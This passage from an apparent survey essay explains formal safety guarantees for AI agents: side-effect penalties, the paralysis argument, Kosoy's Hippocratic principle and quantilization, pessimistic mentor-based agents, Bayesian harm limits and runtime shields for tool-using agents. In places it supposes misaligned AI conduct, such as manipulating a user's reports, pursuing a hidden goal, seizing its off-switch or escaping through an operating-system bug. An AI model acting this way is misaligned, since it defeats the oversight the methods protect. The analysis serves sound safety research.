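The repair makes the penalty depend on predictions of what everyone else will do. It also compares each action with doing nothing. If a car is halfway round a bend, doing nothing could mean running off the road, so almost any steering looks harmless by comparison, including steering that forces another car to brake.

The stepwise baseline removes an agent's incentive to undo its own good work, but it can also discourage the agent from repairing damage it has caused. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, it incurs a penalty at that step. At the next step, the baseline already includes the vase breaking later, so taking the vase off again doesn't reduce the agent's penalty. If the distance measure penalises every change, the agent even incurs a second penalty for saving the vase.

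The distance measure also causes difficulties. A simple measure depends only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. It gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases receives the same penalty as breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues instead use relative reachability, which is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state. This penalty grows with the damage, but by less and less. In a room containing only vases, each either whole or permanently broken, breaking the first puts half of all possible arrangements out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking a second raises the penalty to 0.75, and a third to 0.875. After ten, breaking another adds less than 0.0005.

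Krakovna and colleagues presented the sushi and vase tests as a minimum that a safe and useful agent should pass. They did not claim to have solved the problem, and there may be other bad incentives they had not considered.

A more recent gridworld, from *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), shows that an agent can avoid side effects and still fail to help others. It is based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. In one version of the gridworld, a vat with a person trapped inside stands on the agent's shortest route.

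| What the agent learned from | Vats left whole | People rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| Task reward and side-effect penalty | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| Task reward, side-effect penalty and a term for the trapped person's situation | 0.2% | 99.8% |

The agent with only the task reward rescued people by accident, because it smashed the vat to get past. With the penalty added, it walked around the vat and left the person inside. This made nobody worse off than if the agent had done nothing. Tong and colleagues had to add a separate reason to help before the agent would rescue people deliberately.

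### The value of having no agent

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also uses the inaction baseline, but to judge results rather than penalise changes. It defines the *baseline value* as the average value people would get, by their own preferences, if nobody deployed the agent. The calculation starts when the agent becomes available and includes everything people would do without it. Performance below the baseline value counts as detrimental.

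This avoids both gridworld failures. The customer's meal is part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by taking it away. Saving the vase raises the value above the baseline, so the agent has no reason to break it afterwards. But the method requires designers to specify what people value, which side-effect penalties were supposed to make unnecessary. If the designers leave out vases, the method will not protect them.

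A robot that knocks over one vase falls below the line, but this is hardly a catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues therefore add a second reference point, the *orthogonal value*, for a world whose course has nothing to do with what people want. In the computer game Minecraft, where players build towns from blocks, this might be a random heap of blocks. The definition measures how far an agent's performance falls from the baseline value towards the orthogonal value. Performance *V* is catastrophic to degree η (eta), a number between 0 and 1, if

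*V* ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

In their worked example, the world is a point on a 48-by-48 grid, and people gradually move it towards a place they like. The orthogonal value is 0 and the baseline value is about 7.8. Of this, 4.1 comes from the world's present state and 3.7 from the improvements people are expected to make. An agent that froze the world would score 4.1. It would have damaged nothing that exists, but by this definition it would be 47 per cent of the way from the baseline to the orthogonal value, because it would have stopped everyone else's progress. A starting-state baseline would give that agent a perfect score.

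The baseline value still depends on an estimate of what other people would have done without the agent, and after a few years of widespread use there may be nobody left who works without one. Marklund and colleagues note that their dividing line closely resembles one in a 2021 proposal by Vanessa Kosoy, which compares an agent with one that always hands the decision back to a human.

Their definition supports only a guarantee in expectation. It averages over everything the designers are uncertain about before deployment, including the details of their own preferences, so an agent can satisfy the definition and still leave some people worse off.

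## The paralysis argument: what follows if every indirect effect counts

MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, conclude that if we count all the harm an action leads to, however indirect, a common view of ethics would forbid nearly everything people do, including driving to the supermarket for milk. They consider this absurd and think that people who hold the view must give up part of it.

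### Driving to buy milk

A drive across town makes many other people's journeys slightly longer or shorter. Some of those people will conceive a child that day. About 200 million sperm compete at each conception, so even a tiny change in timing almost certainly produces a different child. That child's actions will in turn change the timing of later conceptions. Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*, estimate that one trip to the cinema will change the identities of nearly everyone alive a century or two later.

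The sources disagree about how many people a driver has to delay. MacAskill and Mogensen say that changing 700,000 days of other people's lives would probably alter a conception, while Wiblin and Harris say 7,500. Wiblin and Harris assume a life of 30,000 days and two children per person, but those assumptions give one conception for every 15,000 days. The argument requires only a substantial chance of altering a conception, so it does not depend on the exact number.

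Some of the new people will cause fatal car crashes, and others will take the place of drivers who would have killed someone. Nobody can predict which effect will be larger, so the best estimate is that the drive causes about as many deaths as it prevents.

The new drivers will hit some people who would have existed anyway, so the drive can make people worse off even if, as one objection holds, it cannot do so to those who would not otherwise have existed. MacAskill and Mogensen expect it to take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected by the drive also owes their existence to it. Even if it takes only a century or two, as Wiblin and Harris say, crashes would still harm people who would have existed anyway for decades.

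### Doing harm and allowing it

For consequentialists, who judge actions only by their outcomes, the deaths caused and prevented cancel out, so the milk is the only outcome left to weigh. Most other moral philosophers accept two principles that stop the deaths from cancelling out.

The doctrine of doing and allowing holds that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing equal harm. In the example from Southan's *Summary* of the argument, knocking someone into a lake where they drown is worse than failing to rescue someone who was already drowning.

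The harm-benefit asymmetry holds that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons for doing an equal amount of good. In a case from the philosopher Philippa Foot, a driver is hurrying to save five people from the tide, and the only way through is a narrow path with someone walking on it. Most people think the driver may not run over the walker. The doctrine of doing and allowing does not fully explain why, because the driver would also be actively saving five people by driving on.

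MacAskill and Mogensen add that doing good yourself has no similar advantage over letting others do it. If you could use a vial of medicine to save one person or give it to someone else who would use it to save five, you should clearly give it away.

As an invented example of how these principles combine, suppose the drive would cause 100 deaths and prevent 100 others. If killing one person to save five is wrong, causing one death must count for more than saving five lives. Suppose it counts as much as saving six.

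| | Drive | Stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people die | Caused: −600 | Allowed: −100 |
| 100 people live | +100 | +100 |
| Total | −500 | 0 |

The milk would have to be worth 500 lives to justify the trip. Even a more important errand, such as saving a child's life, may not justify it, because saving the child has enormous indirect effects of its own. The same reasoning applies to almost any action, which implies that people should do as little as possible.

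### Unknown victims

The driver does not know who will die, when or how. The philosopher James Lenman argues that people need not normally consider effects that even an ideally conscientious person could not foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that this depends on what "foresee" means. If it means knowing that the harm will happen, people may recklessly endanger others as long as they are not certain to hurt anyone. If it means that the harm is likely enough, there has to be a threshold. Suppose people may ignore any chance below one in a million. They could then press a button with a slightly smaller chance of killing someone, even if it would kill a million people instead of one. The acceptable chance must therefore shrink as the harm grows, and the argument already allows for this by weighting each outcome by its probability.

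In any case, the driver can foresee that some people will die. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, compares this to pouring an unknown chemical into a well. Someone who knows that the chemical will eventually poison the water has a reason not to pour it, even without knowing when or with what effects. Unruh also thinks people may take small risks with others' safety, such as by using a gas oven, because everyday life would otherwise be impossible. But this permission does not seem to cover deaths that are almost certain.

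Nye (2014) gives an earlier version of the paralysis argument in *Chaos and Constraints*. In Nye's example, a dictator is about to shoot five people. You can prevent this either by shooting one innocent person or by pressing a button that sends robots to kill four strangers picked from a database of everyone in the world. If only harm to known victims counted, you should press the button, even though three more people would die than if you fired the gun. Nye finds this ridiculous, which seems right.

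### Harm through another person's free choice

Many of the later deaths depend on what other people choose to do. Courts sometimes treat another person's act as breaking the chain of causation. The philosopher Warren Quinn suggested a similar moral limit, under which the stricter rule against doing harm would not cover remote harms that are more directly due to someone else's wrongdoing.

MacAskill and Mogensen reply with the case of an arms dealer. A dictatorship wants weapons to murder civilians, and a rival dealer will supply them if the first refuses. Most people think the first dealer should refuse anyway. The natural explanation is that selling the weapons would be doing harm, even though the dictatorship's forces freely choose to use them.

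The example shows that another person's choice does not always excuse someone who acted earlier. But the dealer, unlike someone driving to the shops, knows what the buyer is planning and supplies the means. *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a closer comparison. Eric is on his way to rob a bank when another driver cuts him off. He arrives a few minutes late, and the robbery goes slightly differently. The delay helped cause that particular robbery, but few people would say that the other driver harmed the victims.

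A more limited exemption, for people who neither know of the wrongdoing nor assist it, therefore seems reasonable. But it does not stop the paralysis argument, because many harms involve no wrongful choice. Nye's version relies on chaos theory, in which a small movement can eventually set off a tornado, whose path nobody chooses. MacAskill and Mogensen consider chaos theory a distraction, but their own example of car crashes also includes harms that nobody chose, since a driver whose attention lapses for a moment has not chosen to hit anyone.

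A long or complicated chain of causes does not excuse the person who starts it either. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a magician's box containing millions of hidden mechanisms. If pressing a button on the box causes the death of someone in the front row, whoever pressed it has killed that person, however the machinery works.

### Only intended harm

In a blog post, *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), Chappell discusses David O'Brien's suggestion that the stricter rule should cover only harm that people intend or use as a means to their goal. This idea is known as the doctrine of double effect. The driver wants milk, and nobody's death helps to get it, so the rule would not forbid the trip.

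This avoids paralysis but weakens the rule in ordinary cases. The driver on the narrow path does not need the walker to die either. The death would be a side effect of saving five people, so the rule would no longer explain why the driver must stop. Chappell notes that another principle can forbid side effects that outweigh the benefits, but here the benefits are greater.

Nye had already raised a similar problem, in which you can save five patients either by taking one healthy person's organs or by delivering drugs along a road where you will run over four trapped people. Under a rule that covers only intended harm, you would take the road and kill four people instead of one.

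Chappell suspects that our feelings about harming people mostly depend on how vividly we notice the victim. We can see the walker on the path, but not someone who will die in a crash a century from now. If that is the only difference, it is a poor reason to treat the two harms differently, and the usual rule against harming people nearby is also in doubt. Chappell therefore partly defends non-consequentialists, then challenges them further.

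### When nobody's risk goes up

Before the drive, it is about as likely to save any particular person as to kill them. The driver gets milk, and nobody else can expect to be worse off. According to Wiblin and Harris, MacAskill is most optimistic about this kind of reply.

The paper rejects the reply, using an example from Frances Kamm. A town is considering buying an ambulance whose computer will not let it stop for a pedestrian if a larger number of patients on board would die as a result. Everyone in the town is equally likely to need the ambulance and to be in its way, so buying it improves everyone's chances of survival, but it still seems wrong to buy it.

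Unruh defends the reply with a different example. A rock on a bridge will probably soon fall onto the motorway. Ann cannot remove it, but she replaces it with an identical rock that is just as likely to fall, though probably at a different moment. If the new rock hits someone, Ann has helped cause the injury, and the original rock would probably have hit someone else. But she has not put any driver in more danger. Unruh concludes that the reason against swapping the rocks is much weaker than the reason against putting a rock on an empty bridge. Unruh's later article, *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), argues that when an action raises nobody's risk, as judged beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it.

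In the trolley case in Henning (2025), *Killing, letting die, and normative inertia*, a runaway trolley is about to kill one person, and someone can switch it to a side track where it will kill another. Henning thinks switching it is wrong because changing course requires an improvement, and exchanging one death for another isn't one. The rock case is different because Ann's rock endangers only people who were already in equal danger, whereas the person on the side track was safe until the switch.

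Unruh answers the ambulance case by considering each kind of harm separately. The ambulance makes people more likely to be run over and less likely to die for lack of treatment, and the second effect does not cancel the first. The shopping trip leaves the risk of each kind of harm unchanged. But these results depend on how finely we divide the kinds. The ambulance passes the test if "early death" is a single kind, and the shopping trip fails it if "death in a crash caused by someone conceived because of this trip" is a kind.

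The arms dealer case is also a problem for this view, because the civilians are in equal danger whoever sells the weapons. Unruh discusses a similar case, in which someone shoots a victim just before another gunman would have, and suggests that we condemn the shooting partly because we can never be sure the victim would not have escaped. This is plausible, but it makes the objection much weaker when a dealer is certain that a rival will make the sale.

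### Staying still has effects too

Staying at home also changes how the future unfolds, and keeping still is sometimes clearly a way of doing harm. Jonathan Bennett describes an earthquake that throws you on top of another person, who will suffocate unless you move. In that case, you would kill them by keeping still.

On Bennett's theory, you make something happen if explaining it requires a fact about you that rules out most of the ways you could have moved. Keeping completely still rules out nearly all of them, so the exact future that follows would be something you made happen. Staying at home would then lose its supposed moral advantage.

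MacAskill and Mogensen answer that a whole future can depend on your keeping still even if no single death in it does. Suppose three people will die if you keep still, and a different two of them will die under each alternative. Each person would still die under most of the alternatives, so only the combination of all three deaths depends on your stillness. MacAskill and Mogensen also doubt Bennett's theory because of a case in which Henry lies still in a sealed room. Dust settles and closes a circuit, and the resulting explosion kills Bill. Most people would say that Henry let Bill die, but on Bennett's theory Henry killed him.

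They admit that they do not know exactly what makes the earthquake case different, so they are not completely sure that the argument requires people to stay still. Unruh assumes for the sake of argument that sitting at home only allows harm. If sitting at home also did harm, Unruh notes, every option would do harm, and people would presumably have to spend their lives minimising it. But if nobody can tell whether driving or sitting still does less harm, there is no reason to prefer sitting still.

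### A life spent on the distant future

MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different way to avoid paralysis. Most people who accept the harm-benefit asymmetry also accept that a large enough benefit can justify harm. Reducing the risk of human extinction might produce such a benefit, because a very large number of people could live in the future. But then the only permissible actions would be those that serve the distant future: "your every motion must be at the service of posterity." Non-consequentialists could no longer object that consequentialism demands too much.

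According to the forum post, this does not avoid paralysis. Anything that makes a long future more likely also makes a long future full of suffering more likely. If harm counts six times as much as benefit, such work would have to add more than six times as much expected good as expected harm. The post calls it "beyond belief" that any current project meets that standard.

The post also argues that an asymmetry strong enough to forbid driving would forbid having children, which most non-consequentialists permit. They may therefore not believe in such a strong asymmetry. But many of them also think it is wrong to kill one person to save five, which requires harm to count more than five times as much as benefit. The objection does not explain how they can hold both views.

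### Limits for a case-by-case guarantee

A case-by-case guarantee is stricter than either moral principle, because a single induced harm breaks it. If it has no limit in time or causal distance, almost any departure from the baseline will eventually leave somebody worse off. If the baseline is doing nothing, only an agent that does nothing could be sure of keeping the guarantee. If the baseline is a careful human driver, an automated car would have to match that driver's journey to a fraction of a second. Working for the distant future would not help, because the guarantee is still broken for anyone left worse off, even if others benefit.

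Each of the other replies suggests a limit:

| Limit on the guarantee | What it would then allow |
|---|---|
| It excludes harm that passes through another person's free choice | Selling weapons to a murderer |
| It covers only harm to victims the agent could identify | Poisoning the well |
| It covers only harm the agent intends or uses as a means | Running over the walker to save five |
| It covers only harm to people whose risk the agent raised in advance | Selling weapons that a rival would certainly have sold |
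| It counts the harm done by staying still, and compares only totals | Injuring one person while sparing another |

The limit based on risk seems the most useful, because it avoids paralysis while protecting each person separately. It is stronger than a guarantee in expectation, which allows an agent to raise one person's risk if it lowers other people's risk by more. But it is no longer a case-by-case guarantee. In another of Unruh's examples, an official running an emergency vaccination campaign can take doses from either of two stores with the same share of contaminated vials, and picks the more convenient one. The choice changes nobody's risk, but someone will almost certainly fall ill who would have stayed well if the official had used the other store.

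This limit also depends on what the agent knows. If the official found out which patients would get the bad vials, those patients would no longer face the same risk as everyone else. People might then try to avoid finding out who will be harmed, as a commenter on the forum post points out about a similar view.

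## The Hippocratic principle: no worse than the user expected to do alone

A promise based on risks judged beforehand must specify whose judgement counts. In March 2021 Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, proposed using the user's. Under the *Hippocratic principle*, an AI should not make things worse on average, according to the user's beliefs, than if the user had handled them alone.

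The principle gives the user a reason to switch on such an AI. The user could instead leave it off and keep looking for a better design alone, but by definition they expect the AI to do at least as well as that.

### The condition

In slightly simplified notation, Kosoy requires that for every *T*

Σ ζ(υ) × max(0, *V*ᵤ(υ, *T*) − *V*ₐ(υ, *T*)) ≤ ε

where:

- υ (upsilon) is a "universe", one hypothesis about how the world works and how the user behaves, and the sum runs over all of them
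- ζ(υ) (zeta) is the probability that the AI gives that universe at the start
- *T* is the event that fixes when to measure the outcome, and it must be certain to happen eventually
- *V*ᵤ is the average value of the situation at *T*, from the user's viewpoint, if the user acts alone in that universe
- *V*ₐ is the same average if the AI follows its own policy
- ε (epsilon) is a small permitted shortfall

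So the user's viewpoint decides how good each situation is, while the AI's probabilities decide how much each universe counts.

The "max" makes this stricter than a guarantee in expectation. Suppose the AI considers two universes equally likely. The user alone would score 50 in both, while the AI would score 90 in one and 20 in the other. The AI's average of 55 is higher than the user's, but under Kosoy's condition the gain in one universe cannot offset the loss in the other. The shortfall of 30 counts at half weight, giving 15, so the AI fails the condition.

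Within a single universe, good luck can still offset bad luck, so the shortfall depends on how finely the designers divide the universes. The drug described earlier raises survival from 50 to 80 per cent but kills the 20 per cent of patients who are allergic to it. If the AI treats the allergy as chance, there is one universe and the shortfall is zero. If "this patient is allergic" is a separate universe, the patient's chance of survival there falls from 50 per cent to zero. With a weight of 20 per cent, that universe contributes a shortfall of 0.1, the same harm that the formula by Richens and colleagues gave. Marklund and colleagues, whose baseline is similar, use a plain average, which lets gains elsewhere offset such a loss.

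### Sharing a keyboard

*My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (Byrnes, 2021) explains the setting with a keyboard that the user and the AI share. At each step the AI either presses the keys or hands control to the user, so the two take turns and have the same actions available. A person and a robot cooking onion soup together would not fit this setting, because they have different arms and move at the same time.

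An AI that always hands control back to the user meets the condition, since everything happens as it would have without the AI, but it is useless. Kosoy therefore wants the AI to do as well as it can for the user while meeting the condition, and proposed a protocol called Hippocratic timeline-driven learning to show that an AI can do better than always delegating.

The user works on a task and regularly reports a forecast that assumes no further help from the AI. The forecast for the next hour might be a 0.01 per cent chance of success, a 0.01 per cent chance of failure and a 99.98 per cent chance of still being at work. The AI watches and learns what the user tends to do and which actions leave the user more hopeful.

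An AI that chose whatever produces the most hopeful report would be dangerous. It might hack the report or manipulate the user, which Kosoy calls corruption and counts as failing the task. It might also fall into a trap, a mistake that nobody can undo. In Kosoy's earlier work, the AI avoided traps by taking only actions it was fairly confident the user could take in the same situation. That works if the user never falls into traps, but real users sometimes do. If a user plays Russian roulette once and survives, the AI should not conclude that the game is safe and arrange for them to play again.

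### Quantilization

Kosoy's solution is a form of *quantilization*, which means choosing at random among the better options instead of taking the best one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to drawing from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. A random draw is very likely to be safe, but a search for the most extreme apple might pick the rotten one every time.

The AI ranks everything the user might do by how well it expects each action to turn out. It keeps the best-looking actions until they make up a fraction *f* of the user's total probability, then picks among them in the user's own proportions. An action that the user would take with probability *p* now has probability *p*/*f* if the AI kept it and zero if not. Suppose the user's harmful actions have a total probability of *e*. In the worst case they all look good enough to keep, so

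risk with the AI ≤ *e*/*f*

| Fraction *f* that the AI keeps | Highest possible risk if the user's own risk is 1% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 100% |

Byrnes describes a version in which the AI draws five samples from the user's likely behaviour and picks the one it judges best. If the user had a 1 per cent chance of acting harmfully, the AI's chance is at most about 4.9 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵), because it can choose a harmful action only if one appears among the five samples. This bound holds even if the AI badly misjudges which actions are harmful, as long as it knows the user's habits.

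The AI has raised one risk fivefold, so it must gain enough elsewhere to offset it. If the user alone has a 30 per cent chance of success, the AI has to raise that chance to at least 31.6 per cent in the 95 per cent of cases that stay safe. If it cannot show such a gain, it returns control to the user.

*Embedded Agency* calls quantilization risky because lowering the fraction seems to improve performance, perhaps until a sudden failure. A quantilizing agent also has no particular reason to build the same restraint into an agent it creates.

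### Why the AI takes short steps

People mostly want help with tasks they expect to fail at. If a user has a 70 per cent chance of failing eventually, dividing that by 20 per cent gives a bound of 350 per cent, which rules nothing out. An early summary of the protocol did not include this problem because it assumed a user who was 99 per cent confident of eventual success. Kosoy replied that the user normally expects to fail eventually but not soon. Byrnes's corrected account instead assumes a user who is 99 per cent confident of not failing within the next hour.

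The AI therefore takes over for an hour, does something the user might have done with a little luck, and plans to leave the rest to the user. If the user then reports a better forecast, the improvement is probably real, because the user is probably still uncorrupted. If failure still seems unlikely in the following hour, the AI can take another short turn.

Twenty turns with a 5 per cent risk each could add up to a 64 per cent risk overall, compared with 18 per cent for a user who runs a 1 per cent risk in each of the twenty hours. The protocol limits the damage by requiring each turn to improve the chance of success. A user who began with a 30 per cent chance of success should therefore never face more than a 70 per cent chance of failure overall. But a user who would have run out of time might now end up manipulated, and both outcomes count equally as failure if the task can only succeed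 or fail.

### What the user and everyone else must be like

Kosoy assumes that no hostile AI is about to attack. If one were, the user might have a 20 per cent chance of failing within the hour. Choosing from the top fifth could multiply that chance by up to five, so the AI could no longer rule out certain failure. The protocol is therefore least useful in an emergency caused by someone else, when the user may need help most.

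The guarantee also requires other people to respond to the AI as they would to the user, because Kosoy's formula assumes that the surroundings react to which keys are pressed, regardless of who presses them. But a supplier who gives the user generous terms out of friendship may stop after learning that software writes the emails, and a fraudster may try tricks on software that would never work on a person. The AI could then learn little about how people will treat it from observing how they treated the user. Quantilization still offers some protection against the fraudster. If the user would send a stranger a password once in 10,000 such situations, an AI that keeps the top fifth of actions would do it at most once in 2,000.

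The user's forecasts must also be reliable. If users put the risk of a trap at 1 per cent when it is really 10 per cent, the bound rises from 5 to 50 per cent. Kosoy admits that such assumptions are strong, and describes the method as solving a simplified problem first and then removing assumptions one at a time. One earlier protocol required the user's most likely action to be the best one. The next required only that the user sometimes take the best action and never enter a trap, and the Hippocratic version requires even less.

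The formula covers only the user, so it protects third parties only as far as the user cares about them. Suppose a builder who cares nothing for the neighbours would, working alone, have a 1 per cent chance of ordering rubble to be dumped on their land. Kosoy's principle allows an AI working for the builder to raise that chance to 5 per cent, and the AI will tend to do so if dumping saves time. The principle compares the situation with and without the AI only for the builder, whereas a careful driver or a court would make that comparison for the neighbours.

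### Objections and replies

One commenter objected that the AI can improve matters only by passing through situations that people recognise as good. Chess programs beat people partly with moves that most players think are bad. Kosoy answered that a Hippocratic chess program would repeatedly steer towards positions that its user likes but would need luck to reach. It would play much better than the user, though worse than an unrestricted program. Kosoy conceded that a Hippocratic AI might therefore be unable to compete with an unrestricted, misaligned one. The user can trust some moves without understanding them, such as those found by an exhaustive search of the game.

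The same commenter worried about an AI with a hidden goal of turning off the stars. It could choose each small action from the user's normal range and still steer towards that goal, because the bound becomes much weaker over many rounds. Kosoy replied that the AI has no distant goal, since in each round it aims only for a good report from the user at the end of that round. The commenter accepted this but pointed out that it makes everything depend on the reports. That seems right, and it is why the protocol has such elaborate safeguards to keep them honest.

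Byrnes doubts that anyone can build the required predictor safely. To judge whether a half-written idea will help a researcher, the AI must already have had the idea and worked out its consequences. Byrnes thinks this takes a system that sets its own subgoals and learns which thoughts are worth having, and such a system might decide that controlling its off-switch would help it learn. Kosoy agrees that this kind of learning is needed and is trying to include it in the theory. Kosoy thinks a proof need not list every way an AI might go wrong, just as a cryptographer can prove a protocol secure without listing every attack.

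The comparison is fair, but cryptographers' proofs don't cover everything either. Kosoy's guarantee covers only what the AI sends through the shared channel, so it would not cover an AI that exploited a bug in its operating system to reach the internet directly. Kosoy has suggested running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but this is extremely slow.

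### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, also let an agent hand over control, in this case to a mentor, which may be a person or any policy known to be safe. The agent keeps a set of models of the world, ranked by how probable they are given what it has seen, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across the set.

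Suppose three models have probabilities of 70, 25 and 5 per cent, and an action would earn 10, 8 and −100 points under them. Asking the mentor earns 3 points under all three. The action averages 4 points, so an agent that maximised the average would take it. A pessimistic agent whose set of models must cover 99 per cent of the probability has to include the third model, so it asks the mentor. If the set only has to cover 90 per cent, the agent leaves out the third and acts.

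Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, while the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with a probability as high as the designers choose, never cause a kind of event that has not happened before. The designers do not have to list the events they fear. But once the mentor has hit a cyclist, the guarantee no longer covers hitting cyclists. Kosoy's bound would at least limit how much more often the AI hit cyclists than the mentor did.

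### A limit on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for a limit that a separate safety program could check before each action. The program considers many hypotheses about the world and updates their probabilities as evidence arrives. Nobody knows which hypothesis is true, but the true one contributes to the average estimate of harm in proportion to its current probability *w*. It follows that

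true probability of harm ≤ average estimate of harm ÷ *w*

If the average estimate is 0.1 per cent and the true hypothesis has a probability of 20 per cent, the real risk is at most 0.5 per cent. The true hypothesis's probability, *w*, is unknown, so the program needs a lower limit for it. Misleading evidence has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever pushing the true hypothesis below one hundredth of its starting probability. If the hypothesis started at one in a thousand, *w* stays above one in 100,000 with 99 per cent confidence. To keep the real risk below 1 per cent, the program would then have to block every action with an average estimate above one in ten million. Bengio and colleagues get tighter bounds by searching for hypotheses that are both plausible and pessimistic.

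This limit can protect anyone the designers name in the definition of harm, including the builder's neighbours. However, it doesn't compare an action's risk with a baseline, so a program that blocks every action with more than a 1 per cent risk of harm would block a swerve with a 2 per cent risk even if staying in lane had a 30 per cent risk.

| Guarantee | Compared with | Harm to third parties |
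|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | The user acting alone | Counts only if the user cares |
| Cohen and Hutter | The mentor's results, and what has happened before | Covered if the kind of event is new |
| Bengio and colleagues | A fixed limit on risk | Covered if the definition of harm includes it |

The mentor and harm-limit proofs both need the true hypothesis to be on the list. Byrnes points out that this is impossible in the real world, partly because a complete description would include the computer doing the calculation. Kosoy and Alex Appel have developed *infra-Bayesianism*, in which a hypothesis can leave parts of the world unspecified. For example, it might specify the digits in odd positions in a sequence and allow any digits in even positions. In traffic, a hypothesis could describe a car's brakes exactly and give no probabilities for what other drivers will do, much as Dalrymple and colleagues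 suggest for Guaranteed Safe AI.

### Later work

Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell found a problem with learned copies of trusted people in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024). A careful predictor of human behaviour must assign some probability to odd behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A capable agent that has to stay close to the predictions can exploit this to behave in ways the person never would. Quantilization has the same weakness if the AI draws from a prediction of the user, because *e* is then the predictor's risk, which may be much higher than the user's. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that is developing a predictor without goals of its own, partly to check the actions of other AI systems.

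*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) considers when people should delegate at all. It notes that patients sensibly trust doctors who spend less time on their case than the patients would like, because the doctors' skill makes up for it. Similarly, an AI that doesn't share all of its user's aims could still meet the Hippocratic principle if it is skilled enough.

*Friend or Foe* (2025) considers a designer who does not know whether a medical AI is helpful or hostile. The designer limits the damage by giving the AI only information that singles out a small group, say 10 per cent of patients. A helpful AI can then get up to 10 per cent of patients the treatment they need, while a hostile one can get at most 10 per cent treated unnecessarily. The limit is reliable when fewer than a third of patients need the treatment. Above that, a hostile AI may be able to persuade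 the designer to treat everyone outside the small group instead.

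## Software agents that use tools: what can be certified

Engineers can calculate a safe gap for a car from its braking distance, but a language-model agent that sends messages, edits files and spends money has no equivalent measure. It acts through tool calls, which are commands to other software such as "send this email" or "delete this file", and some are irreversible. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) apply to these agents reachability analysis, the mathematics behind the Munich group's method for cars.

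### Yes-or-no facts instead of distances

Engineers first choose a few yes-or-no questions about the agent's surroundings, such as whether it is in a protected directory and whether someone has confirmed its next change. The answers form the state. Four questions give 16 states, few enough for a computer to check them all. The engineers also sort the agent's commands into types and mark the states the agent must not reach.

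| For a car | For a software agent |
|---|---|
| Position and speed | A short list of yes-or-no facts |
| Steering, braking, accelerating | Types of tool call: read, write, delete, send |
| Everywhere other drivers could go | Every result a tool call could have |
| A collision | A state such as "a destructive command has run" |
| A standstill | HALT, which hands control to a person |

A program called a shield sits between the agent and its tools. For each state, it has a list of permitted action types, which always includes HALT, and it blocks all others.

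### A certificate calculated from logs

The engineers list every result that each action could have in each state, then use logs of earlier tasks to estimate how often each result occurs. The true probability of a bad result may be higher than its share of the logs, so the calculation adds a margin of up to

½ × √((2/*n*) × ln((2ᵏ − 2) × *R*/δ))

where:

- *n* is the number of logged results used for that action in that state
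- *k* is the number of results it could have (two or more)
- *R* is the number of combinations of state and action to estimate
- δ (delta) is the accepted chance that the logs are misleading

Suppose an agent pays one invoice per task, and 4 of 4,000 logged payments went to fraudsters. With two possible results, 100 combinations and δ at 5 per cent, the margin is 3.2 percentage points. Adding this to the observed rate of 0.1 per cent gives a calculated risk of 3.3 per cent. With 400 logged payments and the same share of frauds, the calculated risk would be about 10 per cent.

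For longer tasks, the software works backwards from the last step, as it does for ACAS X. But it assumes that the agent always picks the most dangerous permitted action, and that each action carries the highest risk consistent with the logs. If the total risk exceeds a chosen limit, the software removes permissions until the risk is within the limit.

The resulting certificate bounds the probability that an agent reaches an unsafe state within a set number of steps. It holds with confidence 1 − δ for every agent that acts only through the shield, however clever or hostile. A company can therefore replace its language model without calculating a new certificate.

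The unsafe states in these examples are defined by what the agent has done, so an agent that halted immediately would never reach them. If that halted agent is the baseline, the certificate limits the probability of induced harm, but only for harms on the engineers' list. It is a guarantee for each individual case only if the limit is zero.

### Tests on a grid and a file system

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a seven-by-seven grid with a forbidden block in the middle, where they knew the true probabilities. With a budget of 10 per cent, one shield had a certified risk of 7.2 per cent and a true worst-case risk of 0.9 per cent. They then built shields from 100 independent sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the certified risk or the budget. The method is conservative, however, and the first shield forbade about half of all combinations of state and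 action.

The second test was a simulated file system in which the agent had to make an authorised change after getting confirmation. The logs came from 4,000 tasks by a competent scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. Several kinds of shield built from these logs performed very differently against a hostile controller:

| How the shield uses the logs | Combinations forbidden | Harm by the hostile controller |
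|---|---|---|
| Treats the observed frequencies as exact | 0% | Every time |
| Forbids anything seen fewer than 10 times | 80.2% | Never |
| Adds the margin for uncertainty | 4.2% | Never |

The first shield gave dangerous actions a zero probability of harm because nobody had logged them. The method with the margin assumes that an unlogged action could have any of its listed results, with any probability, and blocks the action if one of those results could lead to harm. The logs therefore need to cover normal work but don't need to include accidents.

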